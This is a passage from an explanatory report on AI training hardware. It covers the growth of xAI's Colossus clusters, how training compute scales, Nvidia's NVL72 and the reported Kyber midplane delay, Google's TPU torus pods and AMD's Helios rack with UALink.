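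Governments and universities have fallen behind. The best public systems grew 1.9-fold a year, and in early 2025 the largest, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore, had 22% of Colossus's performance. Pilz and colleagues caution that their data cover only 10–20% of the world's capacity, so a single missing system could shift their totals.

### More chips or better chips

The size of a training run is a product of four things:

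training compute = chips × peak performance per chip × utilisation × time

Pilz and colleagues measured 1.6-fold annual growth in both the number of chips and the performance per chip in the leading systems. They cite Frymire's (2024) estimate that the largest training runs became 1.4 times longer each year, and they assumed a constant utilisation of 40%. Multiplying the three growth rates gives a 3.6-fold annual increase in training compute. On a logarithmic scale, chip numbers and performance per chip each contributed about 37% of this growth, and longer runs contributed 26%.

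The compute of the largest runs grew faster than that, about 4.2-fold a year from 2018 to 2024. This is because companies' systems grew faster than the general average, and because training moved from 32-bit numbers to 16-bit and partly to 8-bit ones, which chips process faster. The performance of companies' systems, measured in each chip's fastest number format, grew 3.0-fold a year, and 3.0 × 1.4 is 4.2.

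xAI's Memphis clusters have grown more by adding chips than by using faster ones. Colossus 2 has the computing power of 1,475,000 H100s. Each of its B200s and B300s counts as about 2.5 H100s, so it contains about 580,000 chips. Between the first Colossus cluster and this one, the number of chips grew 5.8-fold and performance per chip grew 2.5-fold, so the additional chips account for about two-thirds of the growth on a logarithmic scale.

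Better chips still save a lot of power and money. Colossus 1 needed 1.39 kW and $53,000 per H100-equivalent in September 2024, while Colossus 2 needed 0.85 kW and $32,000 in June 2026. Matching the November capacity of Colossus 2 with H100s would take 1,475,000 chips and about 2,050 MW, rather than 580,000 chips and 1,246 MW.

A competitor that had to stay with one generation of chips while the leaders moved on would need to multiply its chip count by about 2.5 every year to keep up, instead of 1.6. After three years it would need four times as many chips as the leader for the same performance. It would also need about 2.4 times as much power, because the leading systems' energy efficiency improved 1.34-fold a year. The handicap grows only if the gap between the chips does, so a competitor whose chips improved as fast as the leader's would stay behind by a constant factor.

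### A run ten times the size of Llama 3.1

The same formula shows what a tenfold increase involves. Xu and colleagues' estimate for Llama 3.1 405B was 18,478 H100s for 60 days at 40% utilisation. Here are some ways of doing ten times as much, with power based on Epoch AI's figures for the two Colossus sites:

| Approach | Chips | Days | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | 18,478 H100 | 60 | 26 MW |
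| Same cluster, longer run | 18,478 H100 | 600 | 26 MW |
| More H100s | 184,780 H100 | 60 | 257 MW |
| Newer chips, and more of them | 81,250 B200 | 60 | 177 MW |
| Newer chips, more of them, longer run | about 58,000 B200 | 84 | 126 MW |

In practice, developers do something like the last row. Raising utilisation from 40% to 50% would cut each chip count by a fifth, but that is hard to do while the cluster is growing (Meta's utilisation fell by two percentage points when it doubled its cluster to 16,384 GPUs). Better chips also reduce interruptions because fewer are needed. At Llama's failure rate, 184,780 GPUs would have an interruption every 17 minutes, compared with every 53 minutes for 58,000.

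On Huawei's 910C, the tenfold run would take 234,380 chips for 60 days, 2.9 times the number of B200s. This ratio doesn't change with the size of the run, but the difference grows from about 15,000 chips in the original run to about 153,000. A competitor that can buy or make as many chips as it likes still needs 2.9 times as many, while one with a fixed supply may not have enough for the larger run.

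(This assumes equal utilisation and ignores the overheads of the larger cluster, which would raise the ratio somewhat.)

### Why a longer run can't do the job alone

The run in the second row of the table needs no new chips but takes 600 days. In that time, the developer could have bought a much better cluster and used it to overtake the original run.

Suppose a model has to be ready by date D, and the run stays on the cluster where it starts. Starting earlier gives more time on worse hardware. If the performance a developer can get grows at a continuous rate g per year, a run that starts at time t does an amount of computing proportional to

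e^(g × t) × (D − t)

A run with a fixed finish date does the most computing when it lasts 1/g years, where g is the continuous annual growth rate of cluster computing power. At growth of 2.5-fold a year, g is 0.92, so the best length is about 13 months. A longer run does less computing than one that starts later on a bigger cluster. Better training methods shorten the best length further, because a run mostly keeps the methods it started with. If they doubled the value of each operation every year, the best length would fall to about seven and a half months. These limits are rough, because a developer that can add chips during a run has less reason to wait.

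Developers can therefore lengthen training runs only so far. If run length grew 1.4-fold a year, it would go from 60 days to 13 months in about five and a half years, and all further growth in training compute would then have to come from the chips.

A competitor short of chips can draw on this reserve too. With a third of the leader's capacity, it could match a 60-day run in 180 days and finish four months later. That delay is tolerable for one model, but the run would occupy the competitor's whole cluster for half a year, leaving no capacity for the work that comes before and after the main run.

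### What else the chips are doing

Before committing months of computing to one model, researchers train many smaller ones to compare designs and data mixtures. After the main run, they use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to good scores. Generating the attempts takes a lot of computing, and serving customers requires more.

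This helps explain why the largest clusters have been so much bigger than the largest training runs required. Pilz and colleagues found that from 2019 to 2025 the leading company systems had about ten times the performance those runs needed, not counting what experiments needed. They rated each system at its fastest number format, which many runs didn't use, so the real margin was probably smaller. Even so, a competitor that wants to match a particular model doesn't need a site as large as the one where its rival trained it.

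The chips at a site do not necessarily all work on one job, as Epoch AI notes about its own rankings, and the buildings may not even share a network. In February 2025, when Colossus 1 had 200,000 GPUs, xAI reported running jobs on more than 150,000 of them. In September 2025, Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025) still considered Colossus 1 the largest single cluster in full operation (leaving aside Google, which trains across several data centres), although New Carlisle had passed it in total capacity in June.

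In its filing, SpaceX describes xAI as the first company to deploy a coherent gigawatt-scale training cluster, but the 1.0 GW it reports is the sum of Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), SpaceX says it was training Grok 5 at Colossus 2 while renting capacity at both sites to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month through May 2029. Anthropic has taken all of Colossus 1, and Cursor uses part of Colossus 2.

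So some of the growth in Memphis reflects demand for running models, and 1,475,000 H100-equivalents is not the minimum needed to train one. Training runs on that scale may be coming, though. In late 2025, Epoch AI projected that the largest run two years later could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents if trends continued. That is more than any site had a year after the projection, so a developer might have to spread such a run over several sites.

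A shortage of power may stop the trend. Pilz and colleagues extrapolate to a leading system in 2030 with two million chips that costs $200 billion in hardware and needs 9 GW. They expect the chips and money to be available and consider electricity the most likely obstacle. Colossus 2 is ahead of that schedule. If power demand doubled every year from the 300 MW of Colossus in March 2025, it would reach a little under 1 GW in November 2026. Colossus 2 already needs more than that, even before counting cooling.

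### Cheaper training has not meant smaller clusters

Developers keep finding ways to reach a given level of ability with less computing by improving the model's design, the data and the training recipe. Researchers call this algorithmic efficiency. Because of it, an operation in 2026 achieves more than one in 2019, a difference that none of the counts so far account for.

Sparse models are the clearest example of training that needs less computing. Reflection AI trained one, Beam, on 6,144 GPUs in about three weeks, using less than a tenth of the computing that Llama 3.1 405B took. Training a model like Beam doesn't require a cluster the size of Colossus, so clusters could have shrunk if developers were aiming for a fixed level of ability.

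Developers used the compute saved by better methods to train more ambitious models, and the compute used in the largest training runs kept growing 4.2-fold a year through 2024. Reflection AI put part of the saving from Beam's design into data, training on 50% more tokens than Meta. With Llama's full compute budget, a developer could train a sparse model with about 80 billion active parameters, 3.5 times as many as Beam, on about 80 trillion tokens. More efficient training gives developers a reason to do more training as long as extra compute keeps producing better models.

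Better methods still help a competitor that is behind, but how much depends on its chip supply. Suppose these methods halve the computing needed for a given ability every year, everyone learns of them at once, and the leader's hardware grows 2.5-fold a year. A competitor with a tenth of the leader's computing, growing equally fast, would reach each level of ability about 17 months after the leader. If its computing stopped growing, it would need more than three years to match the leader's current model and would fall further behind with every model after that.

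## Nvidia's NVL72 and Kyber: building a whole rack as one computer

Colossus 2 runs on GB200 and GB300 GPUs, which Nvidia sells mainly in NVL72 racks. In an NVL72, any of the 72 GPUs can send data to any other at a speed previously possible only within an eight-GPU server. This makes some kinds of training much faster, but it also makes the rack hard to build. In July 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that a single circuit board had delayed Kyber, Nvidia's next and larger rack, by more than a year.

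### From eight GPUs to 72

NVLink is Nvidia's own connection between GPUs, which lets one GPU read and write another's memory without going through a network card. In an eight-GPU server, NVLink connects each GPU to a few switch chips, which forward data to any of the other seven. NVL72 extends this arrangement to a rack. Bundles of copper cable connect the GPUs in one set of trays to the switches in another, and data passes through only one switch between any two GPUs.

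The table gives one-way bandwidth. The figures up to Blackwell, the generation of the B200 and B300, come from Devraj and colleagues. The Kyber figures come from *Nvidia*, a SemiAnalysis report by Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026).

| GPU | GPUs per domain | Bandwidth per GPU | Whole domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 8 | 0.3 TB/s | 2.4 TB/s |
| H100 | 8 | 0.45 TB/s | 3.6 TB/s |
| Blackwell, in NVL72 | 72 | 0.9 TB/s | 65 TB/s |
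| Rubin, in Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | 1.8 TB/s | 130 TB/s |
| Rubin Ultra, in Kyber (planned) | 144 | 1.8 TB/s | 259 TB/s |

From the A100 to Blackwell, the bandwidth of a single GPU tripled, while the total bandwidth of a domain grew 27-fold. Outside the domain, a Blackwell GPU's bandwidth still falls by a factor of nine, to about 0.1 TB/s. The drop is as steep as in Meta's H100 cluster, but it now affects only jobs that use more than 72 GPUs, rather than more than eight.

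Nvidia also sells Blackwell GPUs in eight-GPU servers with the same 0.9 TB/s links, so a buyer who chooses the rack is paying for more GPUs in one domain, not faster links.

### Why the GPUs have to sit so close together

An electrical signal weakens as it travels along a copper wire, and it weakens faster at higher data rates. At current NVLink speeds, a plain copper cable works over a metre or two, about the height of a rack. Light in a glass fibre goes much further, but each end of the fibre needs a transceiver to convert between electrical and optical signals, and transceivers cost money, use power and sometimes fail.

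A Blackwell GPU sends 7.2 terabits per second over NVLink. Carrying that through 800-gigabit transceivers would take nine at the GPU and nine more at the switches, or 1,296 for a rack of 72 GPUs. At 15 watts each, they would draw about 19 kW. Patel and colleagues describe an earlier concept that linked eight GB200 racks with plug-in transceivers, and judge that the added cost made it uneconomic.

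Nvidia therefore uses copper wherever it will reach. To keep 72 GPUs within reach, it has to pack them tightly, and then it has to get rid of the heat. Epoch AI's figures for the first stage of Colossus 2 work out at about 2.2 kW of IT power per GPU, including each GPU's share of the other equipment. At that rate 72 GPUs draw about 156 kW, compared with 11 kW for an eight-GPU server at Colossus 1. (The rack itself draws somewhat less, since some of the equipment is elsewhere in the building.)

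If the coolant warms by 10°C, removing 156 kW of heat each second takes about 13 cubic metres of air or less than four litres of water. Blowing that much air through one cabinet is impractical, so NVL72 uses liquid cooling. Data centres that house these racks need pipes and pumps, as well as a very large power supply for each cabinet. Patel and colleagues describe the same trade-off in an Nvidia rack of 256 ordinary processors, where the savings from copper exceed the cost of the extra cooling.

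### What a wider domain does for training

Expert parallelism gains the most. Xu and colleagues estimate that if a developer spreads DeepSeek-V3's experts over 64 GPUs, each GPU sends 59 MB of token data in every mixture-of-experts layer and receives about as much back.

- In an NVL72, all of this goes over NVLink. The two trips take about 0.13 ms.
- In eight-GPU servers, 56 of the other 63 GPUs are on the far side of the network. About 89% of the data has to go through the 0.1 TB/s port, and the two trips take about 1.05 ms.

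DeepSeek-V3 uses about 37 billion parameters per token, spread over 61 layers, so a B200 at its peak 16-bit rate would need about 0.3 ms for an average layer's arithmetic in the forward pass. The exchange takes less time than this arithmetic within the rack, but more than three times as long as the arithmetic when it runs across servers. Developers can reduce the delay by sending each token to experts on only a few servers, or hide it by computing something else during the transfer. DeepSeek did both on GPUs with slower links. Developers using a rack have less need for these methods.

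A dense model gets much less out of a 72-GPU domain. In the earlier Llama example, eight B200s would need about 1.1 seconds at their peak rate for the arithmetic on 8,192 tokens, plus about 0.3 seconds for the exchanges of tensor parallelism. With 72 GPUs, the arithmetic would take only 0.12 seconds, but the exchanges would take about 0.65 seconds, because each GPU still has to send about twice the block in every exchange and a ring of 72 needs 142 rounds instead of 14. Even if the rounds had no delay, the exchanges would take about 0.3 seconds. A developer training such a model would instead put several smaller tensor groups in one rack, and eight-GPU servers can run such groups nearly as well.

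Measurements suggest that actual gains depend heavily on software and on how evenly the work is spread. The 41% gain in *Mixture-of-Kittens* came from better software alone. Devraj and colleagues timed expert exchanges in a 16-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on eight A100s and found that the median GPU spent more than 60% of the exchange time waiting for the slowest one.

### Waiting for the slowest of 72

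Waiting also affects tensor parallelism, where every GPU has the same amount of work. To estimate how it grows, Devraj and colleagues took the computing times they had measured and fitted a standard formula for the largest of many random values:

average wait ≈ b × (μ + σ × (0.58 + ln(n/4)))

Here *n* is the number of GPUs in the domain, *b* is the typical variation in computing time between GPUs, and μ and σ describe how far the slowest of four GPUs usually lags. Only the logarithm changes with the size of the domain, so every doubling adds the same amount of waiting, about 0.7 × *b* × σ. Going from eight GPUs to 72 adds 2.2 × *b* × σ, going from 72 to 144 adds 0.7 × *b* × σ, and going from 144 to 1,152, the largest domain on Nvidia's roadmap, adds 2.1 × *b* × σ.

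That is slow growth, but the estimate may be too optimistic. Devraj and colleagues chose this version of the formula because it gives the lowest estimate. Their measurements better fit a version with more extreme stragglers, in which the wait grows faster.

The waiting is also hard to remove. The slowest GPU changes from one exchange to the next, so there is no single bad part to replace. Fixing the GPUs' clock speeds shortened the wait but slowed training by up to 14%. Dividing the domain into smaller groups didn't help much either. In tests with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, eight GPUs formed two tensor groups of four, and the group without the slowest GPU still had 92–97% of the other group's median delay. The two groups exchange data, so a delay in one soon reaches the other.

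If the formula holds, designers should keep domains smaller than their simulators indicate. When Devraj and colleagues added waiting to a simulator, going from 72 to 144 GPUs added as much communication time as they saved by doubling each GPU's bandwidth from 3.6 to 7.2 TB/s. For a switch of fixed capacity, the best design had up to 42% fewer GPUs than when the simulator left out waiting, each with 1.7 times the bandwidth. Kyber instead doubles the number of GPUs and leaves the bandwidth of each at 1.8 TB/s.

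### When one GPU fails

A wider domain also raises the cost of a fault. Suppose an operator takes the whole domain out of service whenever one of its GPUs fails. The share of the cluster that is out of service at any time is then roughly:

share idle ≈ GPUs per domain × failures per GPU per day × days to repair

Llama 3.1's training run had 0.47 interruptions per 1,000 GPUs per day. At that rate, if each fault idled a whole server or rack for a day, eight-GPU servers would leave 0.4% of the cluster idle, 72-GPU racks 3.4%, and 144-GPU racks 6.8%. Domains of 1,152 GPUs would leave around 40% idle, which is less than a proportional increase because faults would often overlap in the same domain.

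No operator would accept that, so larger domains have to keep working when some of their GPUs fail. One way is to run each job on 64 of the 72 GPUs and keep eight as spares. This holds back 11% of the GPUs, whereas one-day repairs take out only 3.4%, and that loss would exceed 11% only if a repair took more than about three days. But with spares, the operator doesn't have to keep whole racks in reserve, and can run smaller jobs on the spare GPUs until they're needed.

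Spare GPUs don't help with faults in parts the whole rack shares. A coolant leak or power supply fault can stop all 72 GPUs at once.

### Blackwell's slow start and Vera Rubin

In late 2024 and early 2025, Nvidia's suppliers dealt with overheating, leaking coolant and faulty connections between GPUs in the first Blackwell racks, and they needed months to start shipping racks in quantity. Blackwell chips also went into eight-GPU servers, which were much easier to build.

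The successor, Vera Rubin NVL72, has gone more smoothly. It combines Nvidia's Rubin GPUs with its Vera host processors. Nvidia announced in its November 17, 2026 results that the system had shipped. The large cloud companies brought it into production in about a month, half the time they needed for the Blackwell racks, according to *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026). It brought in $20 billion in its first quarter on sale, about a sixth of Nvidia's revenue, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026).

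This is probably partly because Nvidia kept the old rack. Vera Rubin NVL72 uses the same basic design as the Blackwell version, which Nvidia calls Oberon, with 72 GPUs and an all-copper NVLink network. Each GPU's bandwidth doubled, but suppliers and customers already knew how to assemble, cool and repair this kind of rack.

Nvidia is also trying to make the racks easier for others to manufacture. In October it gave the main Vera Rubin rack and tray designs to the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares hardware designs (Dotson, 2026, *Nvidia tackles AI factory scaling bottlenecks with open rack designs*). The designs include liquid-cooling connectors designed to speed up assembly. Joe DeLaere, who leads Nvidia's work on AI infrastructure solutions, said the industry's real bottleneck was "how fast the world can manufacture and deploy AI factories". A competitor can learn from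 these designs but still needs its own equivalent of the GPUs and the NVLink switches.

### Kyber's circuit board

Kyber is the rack Nvidia designed for Rubin Ultra, the GPU it plans to release in 2027. Patel and colleagues describe the version Nvidia showed in March 2026. It has 36 blades with four GPUs each, for a total of 144, and 12 switch blades with six switches each, for a total of 72. The wiring follows from the bandwidth:

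- Each GPU has 72 lanes, and each lane carries 200 gigabits per second each way. That makes 14.4 terabits, or 1.8 terabytes, per second.
- Each switch has 144 lanes, enough for one lane from every GPU.
- In total there are 144 × 72 = 10,368 lanes.

This arrangement also limits the size of a domain. A switch with 144 lanes can't give a lane to each of 288 GPUs, so a larger domain needs a bigger switch, a second layer of switches, or less than full speed between racks. Nvidia plans to add a second layer with optical links. NVL576 would join eight Oberon racks this way, and NVL1152 would join eight Kyber racks in the Feynman generation, due in 2028. Patel and colleagues expect the links inside each rack to remain copper, although Huang has said that NVL1152 would be entirely optical.

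In an Oberon rack, cables connect the GPUs to the switches. A cabled Kyber would need more than 20,000 of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (2026). That is about twice the number of lanes, which would be consistent with a separate cable for each direction. Nvidia replaced the cables with a midplane, a large circuit board that stands upright in the middle of the rack. Compute blades plug into one side and switch blades into the other. Patel and colleagues count two per rack, each serving half of the compute blades.

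The midplane is very hard to make. Trade analyses cited by Tom's Hardware describe a board of nearly a square metre with 78 layers, made by pressing together three 26-layer boards. The gaps between its copper tracks are at most 25 micrometres, narrower than most human hairs. The tracks' impedance, their resistance to a fast-changing signal, has to stay within 5% of the intended value, because any change along a track reflects part of the signal back. One bad track deep inside the laminated board may ruin the whole board, whereas a technician can replace a single bad cable in a bundle of thousands.

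### The reported delay and Nvidia's denial

On July 5, 2026, SemiAnalysis posted that Kyber had slipped by more than 12 months, to 2028, because the midplane was still too difficult to manufacture. Nvidia had worked on a stopgap of two Oberon racks back to back, connected with copper, but cancelled it after cloud companies objected to its "odd design and heavy operational burden" (SemiAnalysis, quoted in The Next Web's *Nvidia's Kyber AI rack slips to 2028*). SemiAnalysis also expected NVL576 to be late or to ship only in small numbers because its optical switches weren't ready. If all of this is right, the largest Rubin Ultra domain in general use in 2027 will have 72 GPUs, the same as Blackwell's.

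Nvidia told Tom's Hardware, "Our roadmap is intact," but gave no details, so it could have meant either the original schedule or one it had already revised. *PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline* (Li, 2026) also reported that Nvidia denied the delay. *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* (Shilov, 2026) noted that Jensen Huang, then the chief executive, made that promise later that month but did not address Kyber. In November Colette Kress, who became interim chief executive after Huang resigned, again said the roadmap was on track, with Rubin Ultra in 2027 and Feynman in 2028.

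These statements don't settle whether Kyber is delayed, because Nvidia had always planned to sell Rubin Ultra in the older Oberon racks as well as in Kyber. Even if no Kyber shipped before 2028, the GPU could arrive on time in Oberon, and Nvidia could fairly call its chip roadmap intact. The press reports of a delay all go back to one series of posts by SemiAnalysis, but the firm follows Nvidia's suppliers closely and gave a specific and plausible cause. A delay therefore seems more likely than not, though its length is uncertain.

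The Kyber case is also more complicated than a finished chip waiting for a rack. About a week before the Kyber report, Nvidia reportedly dropped the version of Rubin Ultra with four processor dies and kept one with two dies and about half the performance. Tom's Hardware attributed this to manufacturing concerns. Even with a working midplane, a Kyber rack using the smaller GPU would have about half the computing power Nvidia first intended. The early Blackwell racks are better evidence that system integration can delay Nvidia even when its chips are ready.

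If Kyber is late, Nvidia will probably lose little in training. A group of 64 GPUs, as in the DeepSeek-V3 example, already fits in an Oberon rack. A group of 128 would have to span two racks and send about half of its expert traffic over the slower network, but this matters only to developers who want to spread their experts that widely. *SemiAnalysis再度盘前爆料* (龙) reports that SemiAnalysis expects Nvidia to fill the gap by selling many more Oberon racks. *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact* (Tu, 2026) reports that supply-chain sources in Taiwan also thought a delay was unlikely to change Nvidia's chip roadmap or its dominance of the market. But SemiAnalysis sees an opening for AMD and Google, whose next systems could have larger domains than Rubin Ultra's.

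Nvidia can tolerate the delay because its individual chips are strong enough to sell in a smaller domain. A competitor with weaker chips relies more on linking many of them closely, so similar trouble with a board, connector or cooling system could delay the one feature that makes its product competitive. It can use optical links instead of a midplane, as Huawei did for its 384-chip domain, but then it has to pay for the transceivers that Nvidia has worked hard to avoid.

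## Google's TPU pods and AMD's Helios: rivals with access to advanced manufacturing

Google and AMD can both order leading-edge chips and high-bandwidth memory without export restrictions, so the time they needed to match Nvidia's systems gives some idea of how hard such systems are to build. Google started more than ten years ago and now joins up to 9,600 chips in one scale-up domain. AMD's chip specifications have looked competitive with Nvidia's for some time, but its first rack-scale system, Helios, shipped only in the second half of 2026.

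### A grid of chips

Google calls its chips tensor processing units (TPUs) and calls a scale-up domain of TPUs a pod. The chips in a training pod form a three-dimensional grid, and each links directly to only six others, two along each dimension. A chip at the edge links to the chip at the opposite edge, which closes every row into a ring and makes the grid a torus. The chips in between forward data bound for a distant chip, so the pod has no equivalent of Nvidia's NVLink switches.

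A torus is easy to enlarge because the number of links grows only in proportion to the number of chips. Each chip connects to six others, and two chips share each link, so there are three links per chip at any size. A torus of 4,096 chips has 12,288 links, while connecting every pair of chips directly would take about 8.4 million.

Most of the links can also be short. *TPU v4* (Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that Google has run since 2020. It is built from cubes of 4 × 4 × 4 chips, each of which fits in one rack with 16 host processors and uses copper cables inside. Only links that leave the rack are optical, which saves money because an optical link cost Google more than ten times as much as an electrical one. There are 144 links inside each cube and 48 per cube between racks, so a quarter of the total are optical.

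### Mirrors that rewire the pod

The fibres from the racks run to Google's optical circuit switches, which use tiny movable mirrors to steer light from one fibre into another. The mirrors hold a path open until software changes it, and the change takes milliseconds. An ordinary network switch instead turns the light into electrical signals, reads the address on each packet and turns the signals back into light.

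A cube has 16 outgoing links on each of its six faces. The fibres from matching positions on opposite faces go to the same switch, so the pod needs 6 × 16 ÷ 2 = 48 switches. Each switch has 128 working ports, enough for two fibres from each of 64 cubes. With 64 chips per cube, that makes 4,096 chips.

The optical network accounted for less than 5% of the system's cost and less than 3% of its power. Those shares look low next to Nvidia's abandoned plan to link eight racks optically, but Nvidia would have needed transceivers at both ends of every fibre, whereas Google's switches pass the light straight through.

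Google adopted the mirrors mainly because it was worried about scale and faults. Each host processor serves four chips, so a pod has 1,024 hosts, and Jouppi and colleagues assume that each is unavailable between 0.1% and 1% of the time. All 1,024 would be working at once only 36% of the time at 0.1% unavailability, and almost never at 1%. With the mirrors, a job can use any working racks in the pod, wherever they are, and software can replace a broken rack with a spare. At 1% unavailability, about 54 of the 64 racks are fully working on average, enough for three jobs of 1,024 chips each.

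A fault therefore removes 64 chips from service, slightly fewer than an NVL72 contains, even though the domain is far larger. At Llama 3.1's failure rate and with one-day repairs, about 3% of the chips would be idle, compared with around 40% for a 1,152-GPU domain that had to stop as a whole. Very large jobs still waste some capacity, because an operator can't count on running two 2,048-chip jobs in one pod. That would require every rack to work, so half the pod is left for spares and smaller jobs.

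The mirrors also let each TPU v4 rack start work as soon as it was ready. Google's previous system, TPU v3, was unusable until engineers had installed and tested all 1,024 chips and every cable, so one late component delayed the whole system. The mirrors also let users change the shape of their part of the pod. A long thin block of 4 × 4 × 32 chips may suit pipeline parallelism, while a cube is better for traffic between all the chips. Jouppi and colleagues report speed-ups of 1.2 to 2.3 times from adjusting the shape and the training settings together.

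### Traffic that suits a torus badly

A torus suits the all-reduces used in data and tensor parallelism, because each chip sends data only to its neighbours in the rings and all the links stay in use at any pod size.

Expert parallelism is harder, because any chip may need to send tokens to any other. Suppose a torus has *k* chips along each side and each link carries *b* gigabytes per second. Cutting the torus in half severs 2*k*² links, because each ring crosses the cut twice. There are *k*³/2 chips on each side, and in an even all-to-all exchange half of what they send has to cross. The most that each chip can send is therefore:

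maximum sending rate = 8 × b ÷ k

A chip's six links could together carry 6*b*. An all-to-all can use at most a third of that in a 64-chip cube (*k* = 4), a sixth with 512 chips, and a twelfth with 4,096. In an NVL72, the switches let every GPU send at full speed to any other, so Google's and Nvidia's domain sizes aren't directly comparable.

Google's latest training chip, TPU 8t, has twice the link bandwidth of its predecessor. Vahdat's *Our eighth generation TPUs* gives 19.2 terabits per second for its sister chip after the same doubling. If that counts both directions, as vendors' figures usually do, each chip can send 1.2 TB/s. A 64-chip cube would then provide 0.4 TB/s per chip in an all-to-all, and the DeepSeek-V3 exchange from the previous section would take about 0.3 ms at best. That is slower than the 0.13 ms in an NVL72 but much faster than the 1.05 ms across eight-GPU servers.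 So a torus can train mixture-of-experts models reasonably well if the developer keeps each expert group compact.

Software can recover part of the loss. TPU v4 users can choose a "twisted" torus, in which the mirrors connect some edge links to different cubes, shortening the longest routes. In tests by Jouppi and colleagues, the twisted torus raised all-to-all throughput by 63% on 128 chips and 31% on 256.

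Distance between chips also adds delay. Gupta and Mugazambi (2026), in *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*, calculate that data crossing a torus of 8 × 8 × 16 chips may need 16 hops (4 + 4 + 8). Google decided this was too many for running models and for generating attempts in reinforcement learning, where messages are small and frequent. Its chip for those jobs, the TPU 8i, uses a network called Boardfly, which connects four chips on a board, eight boards in a group and up to 36 groups through optical switches. Any chip can reach any other in at most seven hops. Google kept the torus for large-scale pretraining.

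### From 256 chips to 9,600

Jouppi and colleagues give the sizes for the first three generations below, Xu and colleagues give the size for Ironwood, and Gupta and Mugazambi give the sizes for the eighth generation.

| System | Largest pod | Network |
|---|---|---|
| TPU v2 | 256 chips | Two-dimensional torus |
| TPU v3 | 1,024 chips | Two-dimensional torus |
| TPU v4 | 4,096 chips | Three-dimensional torus |
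| TPU7x (Ironwood) | 9,216 chips | Three-dimensional torus |
| TPU 8t, for training | 9,600 chips | Three-dimensional torus |
| TPU 8i, for inference | 1,152 chips | Boardfly |

The number of chips in a pod quadrupled twice and had more than doubled again by Ironwood, but the latest pod, TPU 8t, has only 4% more chips than Ironwood. It has nearly three times the computing power. Google now builds larger clusters mainly by connecting pods. Its Virgo scale-out network can connect about 134,000 TPU 8t chips, the equivalent of 14 pods, and Google claims near-linear scaling to a million chips with its own software. It also aims for more than 97% productive time, which is close to what Meta and ByteDance have achieved on smaller clusters.

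The system can train frontier models. Google trained Gemini 3 Pro on TPUs, according to its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, and its card for Gemini 2.5 Flash also lists them. By 2022, TPUs handled more than 90% of the company's training. Google also has nearly 100 TPU customers, some of whom install the chips in their own data centres, according to Vahdat (2026) in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*. Google announced those two chips on November 9, bringing the year's new TPU systems to four.

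### AMD's missing link

AMD's MI355X was slightly ahead of Nvidia's B200 in the earlier chip counts for Llama 3.1 405B, assuming equal utilisation, and it has 60% more memory. But Nvidia could put 72 GPUs in one domain.

In AMD's earlier MI300X and MI325X servers, each of the eight GPUs had a direct link to each of the other seven. This required no switch but fixed the bandwidth between each pair, so a tensor-parallel group of four GPUs could use only three of each GPU's seven links for its own traffic. The design also can't grow much, because 72 GPUs would need 71 links each, or 2,556 in total. Fatima, Ta and Beckmann (2026), in *Analyzing Reverse Address Translation Overheads in Multi-GPU Scale-Up Pods*, say that power, board space and cooling typically limit a single server to between 4 and 16 GPUs. To connect more, AMD needed a switch and links that could reach across a rack.

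Nvidia controls NVLink, so in May 2024 AMD and other companies launched an initiative to write an open alternative, UALink (Ultra Accelerator Link). They published the first specification in April 2025. Like NVLink, UALink lets one accelerator read and write another's memory directly. Each lane carries 200 gigabits per second. Every accelerator connects to every switch, so data passes through only one switch between accelerators.

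The UALink specification identifies each accelerator with a ten-bit number, so a domain can have up to 1,024 of them. In practice, the number of ports on each switch limits the domain's size, because UALink doesn't allow links between switches and each switch needs a port for every accelerator. A full-sized domain would need switches with 1,024 ports, while the switches in Nvidia's planned Kyber rack have 144 lanes.

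### What AMD shipped

Helios puts 72 MI455X GPUs in a liquid-cooled rack, on 18 trays with four GPUs and one host processor each. AMD gives a total bandwidth of 260 TB/s for the links inside the rack and 43 TB/s for the connections to other racks. AMD (2026) marks the second figure as two-way, and the first appears to be two-way too. Each GPU would then have 1.8 TB/s in each direction inside the rack, the same as in Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, and 0.3 TB/s to other racks. Bandwidth would therefore fall by a factor of six at the edge of the rack, compared with nine for Blackwell.

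The table compares Helios with Google's training pod. The figures for the MI455X come from StorageReview.

| | AMD Helios | Google TPU 8t pod |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 72 | 9,600 |
| Memory per chip | 432 GB | 216 GB |
| Peak 4-bit arithmetic per chip | 40 petaFLOP/s | 12.6 petaFLOP/s |
| Peak 4-bit arithmetic in total | 2.9 exaFLOP/s | 121 exaFLOP/s |

(A petaFLOP/s is a thousand trillion operations per second, and an exaFLOP/s is a thousand times that. Training mostly uses 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, which are slower.)

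Google needs more than three TPU 8t chips to match the peak performance of one MI455X, a wider gap than the one between Huawei's 910C and Nvidia's B200. Tom's Hardware also notes that Google's new chips still trail Nvidia's and AMD's in raw specifications. So a company can deliberately choose a weaker chip and make up for it with a large domain. But TSMC makes Google's chips on an advanced process, so they are energy efficient, and Google can order them in very large numbers. A company whose chips are weaker because it can't use such a process lacks both advantages.

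The first Helios racks carry UALink's messages over Ethernet, through switches that HPE and Broadcom developed, instead of using UALink switches. Tom's Hardware's *AMD's Helios MI455X AI platform breaks cover, initial systems use UALink-over-Ethernet interconnects* (2026) warned that this may slow some workloads that depend heavily on the links, and said that versions with true UALink would also be available. Those versions depend on switch chips from other companies, which Tom's Hardware listed earlier in the year as Astera Labs, Auradine, Enfabrica and Xconn.

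Direct memory access over a switched link adds some delay, because a GPU that receives a request has to convert the address into one in its own memory, and the first few conversions are slow. In simulations of 8 to 64 GPUs, Fatima and colleagues found that this made all-to-all exchanges of 1 MB take up to 1.4 times as long, but exchanges of 16 MB only about 1.1 times as long. The 59 MB transfer in the DeepSeek-V3 example would be slowed very little. The delay matters more for running models than for training them, and NVLink requires the same conversion.

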